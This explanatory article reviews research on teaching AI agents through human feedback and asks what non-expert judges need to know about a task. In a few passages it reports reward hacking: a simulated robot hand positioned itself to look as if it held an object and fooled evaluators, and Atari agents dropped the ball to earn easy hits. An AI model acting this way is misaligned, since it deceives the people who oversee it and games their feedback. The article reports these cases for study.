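# What non-experts must know about a task to teach an AI agent by giving feedback

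## How does a person teach an agent by judging its behaviour?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer agent using people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a goal written in code. An agent is any program that chooses one action after another, such as a robot's controller, a program that plays a video game, or a language model that works through a task with software tools. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores each action, and the agent learns by trial and error to earn high scores. With human feedback, people instead watch samples of what the agent does and say how good each one is, or which of two is better, and a program infers from their answers what to reward.

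### Once round the loop

Cheetah, a flat two-legged figure in a physics simulator, is a common test case. Its task is to run to the right as fast as possible. For Cheetah, the simulator's state is the position and speed of every part of the body at a given moment. The agent responds to each state with an action, a set of forces at the joints, and the simulator computes the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. A reward is a number that grades an action in a state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the agent's aim as finding a policy that earns the highest total reward, on average, over a whole attempt.

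Cheetah suits research because it already has a reward function. Experimenters can hide this function from the agent, train on human judgements alone, and then use it to measure how well the agent runs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a Cheetah agent this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), and a lot of later work uses the same training loop.

At the start the policy is random and the figure flails. A program cuts the agent's attempts into segments, which are continuous stretches of states and actions, and shows some of them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. The person may give a preference, which is a choice of the better of two segments, or a rating, which places a single segment on a scale such as bad, neutral or good. Christiano and colleagues asked for preferences. The program then fits a reward model, a neural network that takes in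 a state and an action and outputs a number, by adjusting it until its numbers account for the person's answers. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that it earns more of this predicted reward. The person then judges clips of the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. In practice all these steps run at the same time, without waiting for one another to finish.

The person sees very little of the training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement that went with the paper, reports that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 judgements. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent had roughly 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model scores the behaviour the person doesn't judge, so it generalises from any mistake in the person's judgements to behaviour that no human ever looks at.

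This is also why the teacher has to keep judging new clips as the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the answers at the beginning, using a simulated teacher, a program that answers from the known reward function in place of a person. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. The early clips of clumsy play had shown only part of what matters in the game and did not include the agent's later behaviour.

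### What the program does with an answer

Fitting a reward model requires some assumption about how a person's choice depends on what is in the clips. The standard one goes back to a statistical model by Bradley and Terry from 1952. Let R(A) be the reward model's numbers added up over segment A, and R(B) the same for segment B. Researchers call such a sum a partial return. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

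Suppose the sums are 4 for clip A and 3 for clip B. The gap is 1, so the formula gives a 0.73 probability that a person will choose A. With a gap of 3, the probability would be 0.95. Chess ratings similarly convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. If the person chooses B, the fitting procedure adjusts the network to lower A's sum relative to B's. It does this for all the stored answers together, looking for the set of numbers that makes the whole record most probable.

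The formula uses only the difference between the two sums, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a preference doesn't show whether either clip was good. It also doesn't show which moment of the clip decided the choice. If Cheetah stumbles and recovers in the preferred clip, only a pattern across many answers can show whether the stumble was part of what the person liked.

The formula allows for some error, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for more by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin toss, which keeps the predicted probability at or below 0.95 however wide the gap between the segments. This is a sensible way to account for slips of attention, but it treats mistakes as random, and random mistakes average out as answers accumulate. If a person misunderstands the task, they make the same mistake every time, and it will be fitted as a preference. A more basic question is whether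 people judge by partial return at all, or by something closer to regret, which is how much a segment's decisions lose compared with the best possible ones.

Ratings can also train a reward model. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) fit the model so that clips with higher grades tend to receive higher total rewards. The program sets the cut-offs between grades according to how many clips the person put in each.

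### From hand-given rewards to language models

People were teaching agents by judging their behaviour well before anyone trained a deep neural network on human choices. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) names Cobot, an agent that many users rewarded collectively, as one of the earliest cases. In the 2000s, others trained robotic dogs with clicker methods borrowed from animal trainers, and Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, watched untrained people teach a simulated robot by controlling its reward signal. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which a trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The program learns to predict the key presses, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. According to *A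 Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main theoretical gain from this line of work was the discovery that human feedback differs from an ordinary reward, because trainers grade an action against what the learner can already do. Learning from preferences dates from 2011, and the 2017 work extended it to video games and simulated bodies with many joints. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later, with language models, for which people typically compare two answers to one prompt. For a language-model agent, the segment they judge is a series of commands and results that may run for pages. Most controlled studies of teachers have used small simulated bodies. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), for example, participants spent about an hour reading a description of the objective, practising, rating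 clips of a reaching arm and a hopping leg, and completing a survey on the workload.

### Why ask people who are not experts?

Knox and Stone wanted a method open to "anyone with task knowledge", whatever their programming skill. Such a method is appealing partly because often only the user knows the goal. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes a powered leg exoskeleton that adapts its gait to the wearer's choices. Only the wearer can feel whether the gait is comfortable, even though an engineer can measure it.

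Judging also requires less of a person than demonstrating the task or writing its goal in code. To demonstrate a task, the teacher must be able to do it, and Knox and Stone point out that few people can fly a simulated helicopter or steer a robot with more motors than a joystick has controls. Even able demonstrators may mislead the agent, because people often do not act the way they would want a machine to act, as Kaufmann and colleagues note. Writing the goal in code is no easier. OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip and got a less elegant jump than it got from under an hour of judgements.

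However, Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, which makes it weaker evidence about novices than it looks. DeepMind (2017), which collaborated on the work, had announced that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough in some cases, and gave the backflip as an example of what the system had learned. Christiano and colleagues also judged Cheetah themselves, for lack of time, and left most of the other robot tasks to contractors. Six years later, White and colleagues provided better evidence by having six people who were new to the simulator train the same robot to flip. The best of the resulting agents succeeded.

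Bıyık says that adapting a general-purpose robot to a new task usually takes hundreds of expert demonstrations, mostly given by remote control. Judgements take less work. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing in the same run. But a choice between two clips provides only one bit of information, and Bıyık warns that the number of rounds needed can become impractical for ordinary users.

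In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) used the proverb "everyone's a critic" to sum up the hope that people who aren't experts at a task can still teach an agent by judging its behaviour.

### Recognition takes knowledge

A person who judges an agent's behaviour still needs to understand the task. OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that the algorithm's performance is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like, and that someone with a poor grasp of the task may give less helpful feedback.

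A trainer can know the goal and still punish the right move, as one of Knox and Stone's tasks shows. In Mountain Car, a small car sits in a valley and has to reach a marker at the top of the right-hand hill. It must rock back and forth to build up momentum. Someone who knows only the goal would see the car roll left, away from the marker, and reasonably press the key for disapproval, punishing the move that makes success possible. Knox and Stone instructed the AI students and postdocs among their trainers to drive the car themselves first, until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. Knox and Stone also warned that a trainer might settle for an agent that was "good enough" when it could be much better.

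Those trainers understood learning algorithms but lacked task knowledge, meaning knowledge of the goal, how the environment works and which behaviour is possible in it. For Cheetah, that includes being able to tell a lunge that begins a stride from one that begins a fall, and knowing roughly how fast a good runner goes. Task knowledge is easily confused with knowledge of machine learning because "non-expert" has several meanings in this literature. White and colleagues use it for people with no prior knowledge of the simulated environments, while Bıyık uses it for everyday users without training in robotics. Here a non-expert teacher is anyone who gives an agent feedback and lacks prior experience of the task, of machine learning or of both, and it matters which is missing.

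A physiotherapist who trains a rehabilitation robot knows the task but is new to machine learning. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues assume this kind of teacher in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, with some relevant expertise in the task but none in robotics, machine learning or teaching. Such a person can tell good movement from bad but cannot see what effect the feedback has, and *Grounding Insight* (2026) describes teachers of this sort as often unsure whether the agent is learning at all. By contrast, an AI student who has never seen Mountain Car knows that prompt and consistent signals help, but cannot yet say which moves to reward. The 2017 contractors were unfamiliar with both the environments and the algorithm.

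There is a little evidence on which gap in a teacher's knowledge matters more. Knox and Stone found that, of the nineteen people who trained Mountain Car agents, the four without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better. Four people are very few, and every trainer had a practice run before the results counted. Still, the finding fits the idea that a teacher doesn't need to know computer science if the task is clear.

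### Usable feedback

A teacher's success depends on what the agent learns. Feedback is usable if it leads the algorithm to learn a goal or behaviour closer to the intended one. Feedback can have several more familiar good qualities and still not do this.

Sincere feedback can still teach an agent the wrong behaviour if the evaluators lack a fact about the scene. OpenAI describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators approved in good faith, and their approval trained the agent to repeat the trick. Visual cues that made depth easier to judge solved the problem.

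Consistent answers can also be wrong. A person who believes that fast runners leap high might pick the higher-leaping clip of Cheetah every time. The answers all agree, the reward model fits them easily, and the agent learns to jump. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats precision, or stability over repeated judgements, as separate from freedom from bias. It also separates a teacher's uncertainty from both. The person who favours high leaps may be quite certain, while someone who hesitates over two nearly equal clips may still choose the right one.

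Even a correct answer can leave the reward model almost unchanged. Under the standard formula, how much an answer changes the model is proportional to one minus the probability the model had already given that answer. If the model gave clip A a 0.73 probability of being chosen and the person chooses A, this factor is 0.27. If the model gave A a probability of 0.99, the factor is only 0.01, though the person spends the same few seconds answering. Metz and colleagues call how much an answer adds its informativeness, and note that a person giving feedback may find it hard to judge.

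Feedback can be usable without being flawless, but no one can tell whether it is usable by looking at the answers alone. The direct test is to train an agent on the answers and see what it does. Researchers can score the Cheetah agent with the hidden reward function, but no such function exists for a backflip, so someone who knows what a good backflip looks like has to watch.

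## What does a person need to know before a judgement carries information?

A person's judgement depends on both what they want and what they believe is happening. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) represents the judgement of a clip as a sum over the clip's features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". Each feature adds how much the person likes it, weighted by how strongly they believe it is there. The program receives only the total, so it could not distinguish whether OpenAI's evaluators liked a robot hand that hovered or believed that the hand was holding the ball.

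A person can see a whole clip and still lack the knowledge to judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof, which a reader may be unable to check even with every line in front of them. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue more generally that people's prior knowledge affects which situations they can judge. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, list the effect of a teacher's understanding of the task among the field's open questions. Answering that question first requires specifying what a teacher can understand about a task.

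### Goal, environment, agent and range

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) built a small delivery game to study how people choose between clips. The game makes the parts of task knowledge easy to tell apart. A van moves over a map one square at a time. A move costs $1 on plain road and $2 on brick. A coin adds $1 and a roadblock takes $1 away. Reaching the destination pays $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the game.

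A judge needs to know the goal and its trade-offs, not only that the van should reach the destination. When Knox and colleagues quizzed their participants on the goal, the full-credit answer was to maximise profit, and one of the wrong answers was to collect as many coins as possible. A judge who believes the wrong answer will favour a van that goes out of its way to collect coins. A subtler mistake is to treat brick as forbidden. Driving around a single brick square saves one dollar but takes two extra moves, which cost more than that, so a judge who rewards the detour is teaching the van to lose money.

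A judge needs to know **how the environment works** to foresee what will happen after a clip ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. A judge who counts only the damage on screen will choose the car that is about to crash.

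**What the agent can perceive and do.** The van moves only up, down, left and right, so a staircase path across the map is as short as any other route. A judge who thinks the van can move diagonally will mark the staircase down as indecision. A judge also needs to know what the van can perceive. If its program received only the contents of the neighbouring squares, the van would have to search for the destination, and a judge looking at the whole map might punish the search as aimless driving.

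A person needs to know the range of possible behaviour, from worst to best. Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily recognise bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most squares, which they consider typical of many tasks. A judge who has only watched vans run into sheep may approve of any van that survives, including one that drives in circles. Similarly, a judge who has only seen Cheetah fall may wrongly call a steady shuffle good.

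These parts depend on one another. A person needs to know the goal, the environment and the agent's abilities to know how good the best behaviour is.

### What a clip leaves out

Foresight can be defined exactly. Let V\*(s) be the highest total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it acts as well as possible. Let Q\*(s, a) be the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible after that. A segment then has three scores that a judge might go by:

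Partial return = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Change in expected return = partial return + V\*(end) − V\*(start)

Regret = the sum, over every decision in the segment, of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

Change in expected return is the sum of the rewards in a segment plus the change in the agent's expected future reward between the first state and the last. Regret adds up how far each decision falls short of the best one available, so a segment with only best decisions has a regret of 0. Each score can be used in the preference formula given earlier, with a minus sign in front of regret because less regret is better.

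If the environment is deterministic, Q\*(s, a) is the reward for the move plus V\* of the next state. The values of the intermediate states then cancel, so regret equals V\*(start) − partial return − V\*(end), which is the negative of the change in expected return.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, show how the scores can differ, using a pair of segments much like these. Each move scores −1, a coin scores 1 and then disappears, and reaching the goal scores 50. The van starts five moves from the goal. In segment A, it drives three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In segment B, it drives three moves towards the goal and collects no coins.

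| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best total from the start | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 5 = 45 |
| Best total from the end | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Change in expected return | −1 + 42 − 45 = −4 | −3 + 48 − 45 = 0 |
| Regret | 4 | 0 |

Comparing the two clips by partial return puts A ahead by 2, and the preference formula gives a 0.88 probability that a person will choose A. Comparing them by regret puts B ahead by 4, and the formula gives a 0.98 probability that a person will choose B.

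Partial return is the only one of the three scores that a person can work out from the clips alone, provided they know what moves and coins are worth. The other two scores contain V\*, which depends on moves the van has not made. To estimate it, a judge has to know where the goal is, what lies on the way, how the van can move and what good driving would achieve from the van's position. A judge who doesn't know where the goal is can compare only partial returns and will usually choose A, which teaches the van to drive away from the goal.

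Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, and that this will be less true of people with less expertise. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between partial return and regret, objects to the same assumption. It also suggests that people may learn about the task from the clips and extrapolate from what they learn, which would help novices. That could work for a van whose destination is on screen, but hardly for one whose destination is off screen.

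Judging a language model's unfinished work raises the same problem. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge a partial chain of reasoning by imagining how it will continue. Which of two fragments they prefer can therefore depend on whether they imagine a good ending or a bad one. Kim and colleagues take their evidence about people from earlier psychology. Their own experiments show that a training method built on this idea does better on mathematics problems and on existing preference data. If they are right, someone who can't continue the reasoning has little basis for judging an unfinished piece of it.

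### What people chose once they knew the game

To find out which score people's choices follow, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants first learned the game by reading the rules and driving the van on practice maps, each designed to teach one or two ideas. They then played twice on the map used in the study before judging 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Most clips were three moves long, and the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret disagree.

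Knox and colleagues then discarded most of the participants. They removed 58 for low scores on the comprehension quiz and another 35 for at least once preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 choices.

Regret predicted these choices modestly better than partial return. The researchers measured prediction error with a loss, where lower is better and pure guessing scores 0.69. Partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Guessing assigns a probability of 0.50 to the choice a person made, while partial return typically assigns it about 0.54 and regret about 0.56. Neither measure comes close to predicting every choice.

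In another test, Knox and colleagues took pairs with the same difference in partial return and checked whether the van's change in prospects still affected the answers. It did, with a correlation of at least 0.3. When they estimated the weight of each factor from the data, the value of the final square counted almost as much as the rewards collected on the way (0.94 to 1). The value of the starting square counted about half as much. Participants evidently cared where the van ended up, and gave less thought to how well it could have done from where it began.

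The choice of score also affected what an agent learned. With small sets of these human choices, the program produced near-optimal driving more often when it assumed regret than when it assumed partial return. With the largest sets, it always did so under both assumptions, but extra data had helped partial return. On the first batch, assuming partial return had led to driving worse than random, so the researchers collected additional kinds of pairs specifically to improve its results.

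All of this evidence comes from people who knew the task. The participants were new to the game that day, but they completed a lesson, a practice session and an exam before their answers counted. Someone who had never learned where the destination was could not have weighed the final square correctly. The results show that people use foresight when they have it, but they don't show how an untaught judge would have chosen.

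### Do people judge decisions or outcomes?

The success of regret in the 2022 study could mean that people naturally judge the quality of decisions, or that they judge how things turned out. The study can't distinguish between the two because nothing in its delivery game is left to chance. Regret is then the change in expected return with the opposite sign, so a participant who cared only about what the van earned and where it ended up would fit the data just as well.

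Regret and change in expected return can rank the same two clips differently when outcomes depend on luck. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better decision because it is worth 0.5 on average. Suppose one clip shows an agent taking the gamble and losing, and another shows an agent playing safe. The losing gamble has a regret of 0 and the safe choice a regret of 0.5, so someone judging the decisions should slightly favour the gambler. The change in expected return is −10.5 for the gambler and −0.5 for the safe player, so someone judging the outcomes will almost certainly choose the safe player.

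Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome by adding tunnels to the delivery game. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another at random, so a sensible decision can end badly. They asked one group which path "reflects better decision-making" and another which path they would "prefer to start with", a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up. Neither question significantly shifted people's choices towards the score it was meant to encourage, and the second shifted them towards the regret score instead. Each group had only ten people, so these results are weak evidence.

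Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe regret as people's natural tendency because participants who had not been trained to follow any particular score still leaned towards it. But these participants, too, had first learned the rewards and played the game. They knew the task, and "natural" here means only that nobody had taught them how to judge. The tendency also depends partly on the question, since in the game without tunnels, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" was enough to shift choices towards partial return.

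Psychologists have tested this more directly and found that outcomes influence how people judge decisions. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the results of medical decisions and gambles, then asked them to evaluate the decisions. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker, but they still rated the same decision higher when it had turned out well. One of these experiments had 20 participants, and Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*.

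Everyone in the new study read about a man with a heart condition and an operation that would relieve his pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but that killed 8% of patients. Participants had to answer questions about these facts correctly before they could rate the decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. When a physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. When the patient had made it, the gap was smaller, with averages of 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a failure. Even people who said that outcomes should not count gave lower ratings after a failure.

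A written medical case is very different from a three-move clip of a van, and these participants rated single decisions instead of choosing between two. But they knew the odds, so missing task knowledge can't explain the gap. Taken together, the evidence best suggests that people look beyond the rewards in a clip when they know enough to do so, but that luck still affects their judgements.

Judgements based on outcomes alone can lack information the program needs in training. In the gamble, a person who consistently judges by rewards received will prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. They will give the same answers if the prize is 9, although the gamble is then a bad decision. Knox and colleagues use this case to prove that a program cannot learn from such answers whether to take the gamble, however many it receives.

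### When errors average out

Novices arguably don't need to know very much. Random mistakes average out, so collecting more answers may be cheaper than teaching people the task. Lindner and El-Assady note that most existing methods assume people are noisy but unbiased.

According to *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), repeated answers reveal a person's preferences if, for every pair of segments, the person chooses the one they really prefer more than half the time. If judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority answer of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time.

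Random slips do little harm in the delivery example. Suppose the judges know where the goal is but answer one question in ten by tossing a coin. The share choosing B falls from 98% to about 93%. A program fitting the standard formula would estimate B's lead at about 2.6 instead of 4, but would still put the clips in the right order. Knox and colleagues excluded people for preferring a sheep collision even once in 40 or 50 answers, so some of those excluded may have made only this kind of mistake.

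Judges who don't know where the goal is make a different kind of mistake. They choose A 88% of the time for the same reason, so adding more of them only strengthens the program's estimate that A is better. If judges are right 40% of the time on some pair, a majority vote of 101 judges will be right about 2% of the time. Checking whether the judges agree won't expose the problem, because they mostly do. In a mixed crowd, informed judges can outvote the others on this pair only if less than about 56% of the crowd is uninformed.

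Errors of this kind are likely wherever a task misleads people. Everyone who knows only the goal of Mountain Car has the same reason to punish the car for rolling backwards. Marklund and Van Roy construct a similar case on a grid, where a robot has to reach a treasure on the right. A judge wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge will reappear on the right, and so prefers a clip in which it moves left. If a program is given the real layout and designed on the assumption that the judge knows it too, it will infer that there is something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy show that this error can persist even after infinitely many choices.

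*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines a related problem, in which a program treats choices based on regret as if they were based on reward. In the delivery example, such a program could learn that a move towards the goal has no penalty and a move away has a penalty of 2, when in fact both have a penalty of 1. The learned penalties differ because of where the judge thinks the goal is, so if the judge is wrong about its location, the penalties will be wrong as well.

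Marklund and Van Roy believe a better model of the judge can solve this. From each choice, their program learns the rewards and, separately, how promising the judge thinks the final state is. The judge's mistaken beliefs about the environment can then affect the second estimate without distorting the first. They tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated judges who shared a goal, but one believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The program recovered nearly the same rewards from both, after roughly 15,000 choices each.

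That is a lot of answers for 25 squares, and the simulated teachers chose exactly as the program assumed. Marklund and Van Roy find that their own method also fails if people with false beliefs choose by regret instead. Lang and Forré propose a related remedy, where the program assigns feedback to what the judge believes happened, but they develop it only in theory. Neither approach yet gives a practical reason to leave novices uninformed.

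Choosing the clips carefully is a simpler way to reduce what a judge needs to know. If two clips end in the same state, their future prospects are equal, so the judge doesn't have to predict what happens next. Marklund and Van Roy's simulated teachers also taught the rewards faster with such pairs. Comparing complete attempts from the same starting point has a similar advantage. Knox and colleagues show that regret and partial return give the same answer for these attempts if nothing is left to chance, because no future remains to be estimated. The judge still has to know what counts as a good result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most human feedback on language models concerns single replies, for which the differences between the scores largely disappear. They expect their work to be more useful for tasks that run over many steps.

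## How much worse is feedback from people who do not know the task?

To measure how much worse feedback is without task knowledge, an experimenter would compare agents trained by two groups of teachers who differ only in what they know about the task and who judge the same number of clips for the same algorithm. The studies with real people only approximate this design. They compare newcomers with a single expert, with a program that reads the game's score, or with one another.

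### Twenty newcomers and one author

White and colleagues recruited 20 people with no prior knowledge of the simulated robots. Seven taught Cheetah to run, six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip, and seven taught Swimmer, a jointed chain that propels itself through fluid. They first watched sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour, and could ask for a mock test. Each then spent 30 minutes rating single clips on a two-point scale and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, in random order. The agents learned during these sessions and then continued training alone, to a total of 4 million steps.

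One of the authors also gave feedback on Cheetah and Swimmer. In both tasks, and with both kinds of feedback, the author's agents outperformed the newcomers' average.

This evidence is weak because the author trained only one agent for each combination of task and method. In reinforcement learning, equally good feedback can produce a better or worse agent depending on which movements the policy happens to try. Even if the author had taught no better than the newcomers, each of the four agents would have had roughly an even chance of beating the newcomers' average, so all four would have beaten it about one time in sixteen.

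A single failure also made one of those averages easier to beat. One newcomer's ratings produced a Cheetah agent that ended with a reward below −10, while all the other Cheetah agents ended above zero and most above 20. If the other six newcomers' ratings had each produced an agent that ended on exactly 20, the average of the seven would be about 16, and an ordinary run would beat it.

White and colleagues suggest that some participants who did very badly on Cheetah may not have understood the task. That is plausible, but each participant gave both ratings and preferences, and one of these participants' preferences trained an agent that finished with a score above zero. Someone who misunderstood the goal should have done badly with both methods, unless they corrected themselves between sessions. Confusion about how to enter a rating, or bad luck in training, would explain the result equally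 well.

Even if the author was the better teacher, task knowledge may not be the reason. The author also knew how the algorithm used the answers and had a stake in the experiment's outcome.

White and colleagues argue that it may be more meaningful to look at participants who did reasonably well, and they plot the top three newcomers for each task. In these plots, ratings consistently beat preferences. The plots show that some people can train a good agent within half an hour of first seeing the robot. But because White and colleagues picked the top three by their agents' scores, the plots can't show what to expect from the next newcomer, or whether the top three understood the task better than the rest. If seven equally good teachers differed only by luck, and their results followed a bell curve, the best three would still average about 0.8 standard deviations above the group mean. Leaving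 out the weakest results also removes the cases that might show how much harm a misunderstanding does.

The newcomers gave plenty of feedback, at about 14 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute. That is roughly 420 ratings or 260 preferences in half an hour. On Cheetah, a preference took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

In a questionnaire, participants said they found giving preferences between clips more demanding and discouraging than giving ratings, and they felt they had done the task better with ratings. They liked the two methods equally, though, and one person preferred comparing clips because it was harder. Participants filled in the questionnaire right after each session, before the agent had finished training, so their sense of success reflects how the judging felt and is weak evidence of how well the final agent performed.

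### Fifty untrained trainers

If newcomers differ widely, comparing a few of them with one expert may reveal more about those individuals than about expertise. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, studied these differences in 50 adults with no training in the algorithms or the tasks. Participants watched an agent play and continuously rated how well it was doing by moving a mouse over a window. After ten minutes, a program trained to imitate their feedback gave it in their place for another ten.

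The agents played a bowling game and two maze games. In the mazes, they could see only the areas near where they had been. The goal was to find a treasure in one maze game and to catch a fleeing opponent in the other.

Feedback from the untrained teachers helped in the maze games, where Zhang and colleagues report a success rate up to 30 percent higher than the same learning algorithm achieved without human feedback. Averaged over all 50 people, the agents were also up to 40 percentage points ahead of an updated Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER that learns from presses of a positive and a negative button. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

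However, this was a lenient test of novices because GUIDE adds the person's feedback to the game's own reward, which in the treasure game is 10 points for reaching the chest and −1 for every step. A teacher who misjudged the agent could slow it down, but the agent still received the true goal through the game's reward. Deep TAMER learns only from the person, so the mouse feedback may explain only part of its 40-point deficit.

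People described as untrained may also have been told about the task beforehand. *CREW* (2024), a paper from the same laboratory, describes the software and a companion experiment in which 50 people taught agents the same games with the two-button method. Before each game, they watched a video that explained the rules. For the mazes, they also learned from the video that the agent could see only its surroundings, so they didn't have to guess whether its wandering was a search or a mistake. They knew the goal and only had to work out what good play looked like.

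Before the teaching began, participants in both experiments took six short tests:

- lining up a ball with a distant target by eye
- clicking as soon as the screen changed colour
- predicting where a moving ball would be one second later
- spotting which of three shapes was not a rotated copy of another
- finding the piece that fits a given shape
- recognising a maze after watching an agent move through it

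Zhang and colleagues found that people who did better on the tests trained better agents. The two shape puzzles were the strongest indicators overall, and in the chase game, people with quicker reactions tended to train better agents.

The strength of the relationship is unclear. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 7.522, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. They also report a p-value of 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship this strong in about one in a thousand studies. If the p-value is right and covers all 50 people, the correlation would be about 0.45, and the test scores would account for roughly a fifth of the variation between agents. This estimate is reconstructed from the p-value alone.

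The companion experiment found a similar pattern. In the treasure game, people who scored better on predicting the ball and on both shape puzzles tended to train better agents. In the chase game, people with faster reactions did, and in bowling none of the tests was related to agent performance. Five tests and three games make fifteen comparisons, so about one would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and four did. *CREW* draws no general conclusion from these results, and a second experiment by the same laboratory is not independent confirmation.

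Reaction speed matters because the program must decide which action a judgement refers to. GUIDE assumes that people respond two seconds late in bowling and one second late in the mazes, delays that Zhang and colleagues chose after trying the games themselves. A participant who reacts more slowly than the researchers did will praise or punish the wrong move, however well they understand the game. In *Pref-GUIDE*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, Ji and Chen describe real-time scores as often noisy and inconsistent. Some of what looks like poor judgement in a novice may therefore be poor timing, which matters much less when people can watch a finished clip and judge it at their own pace.

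### Random slips and wrong goals

An older study, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), better separates careless mistakes from mistaken goals. The researchers trained agents on nine video games, using recordings of an experienced player and preferences between 1.7-second clips. In most runs, a simulated teacher supplied the preferences by comparing the points scored in each clip. In other runs, the preferences came from contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, who were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. The longest runs used 6,800 judgements.

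In most games, agents trained on the contractors' feedback did about as well as those trained on the simulated teacher's. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a dangerous maze of rooms and seldom scores.

Ibarz and colleagues estimated the contractors' error rate at between 5% and 10%. To measure the effect of random errors in this range, they had the simulated teacher give wrong answers at different rates. At the contractors' rate, the damage was minor in most games but severe in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because points are rare there. Most pairs of clips contain no points, so the reward model depends on a few informative answers, and each wrong one among them does more harm.

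The failures in Pong and Breakout came from the contractors giving priority to hitting the ball over scoring points, not from random errors. In a clip of less than two seconds, a hit looks like good play, and often it is. But the agents learned to drop the ball sometimes, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors punished the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive.

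The contractors also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This encouragement trapped the agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, although Ibarz and colleagues had thought it might help in the games that need exploration.

More answers cannot correct a mismatch between the contractors' goal and the game's. In these games, even a small mismatch could ruin an agent's performance, while accidental mistakes in 5–10% of answers mostly did little harm.

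The results don't show how much worse novices are than experts. The simulated teacher knew the score of every clip exactly, which no human judge could. An experienced Pong player might also reward a good return, so the gap between the contractors and the simulated teacher includes mistakes that experts would make too. Ibarz and colleagues also had only one run for each combination of game and number of human judgements. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, which had eight participants, reports only a small gap between agents trained on human ratings and agents trained on simulated ratings.

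### Expert in what?

Studies often classify people as experts or non-experts by background, which may have little to do with the knowledge needed to judge an agent's behaviour. In an experiment in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 16 people taught a program to swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. Three had no background in computer science, but all 16 were told the goal and what good and bad behaviour looked like, so the three lacked knowledge of machine learning more than knowledge of the task.

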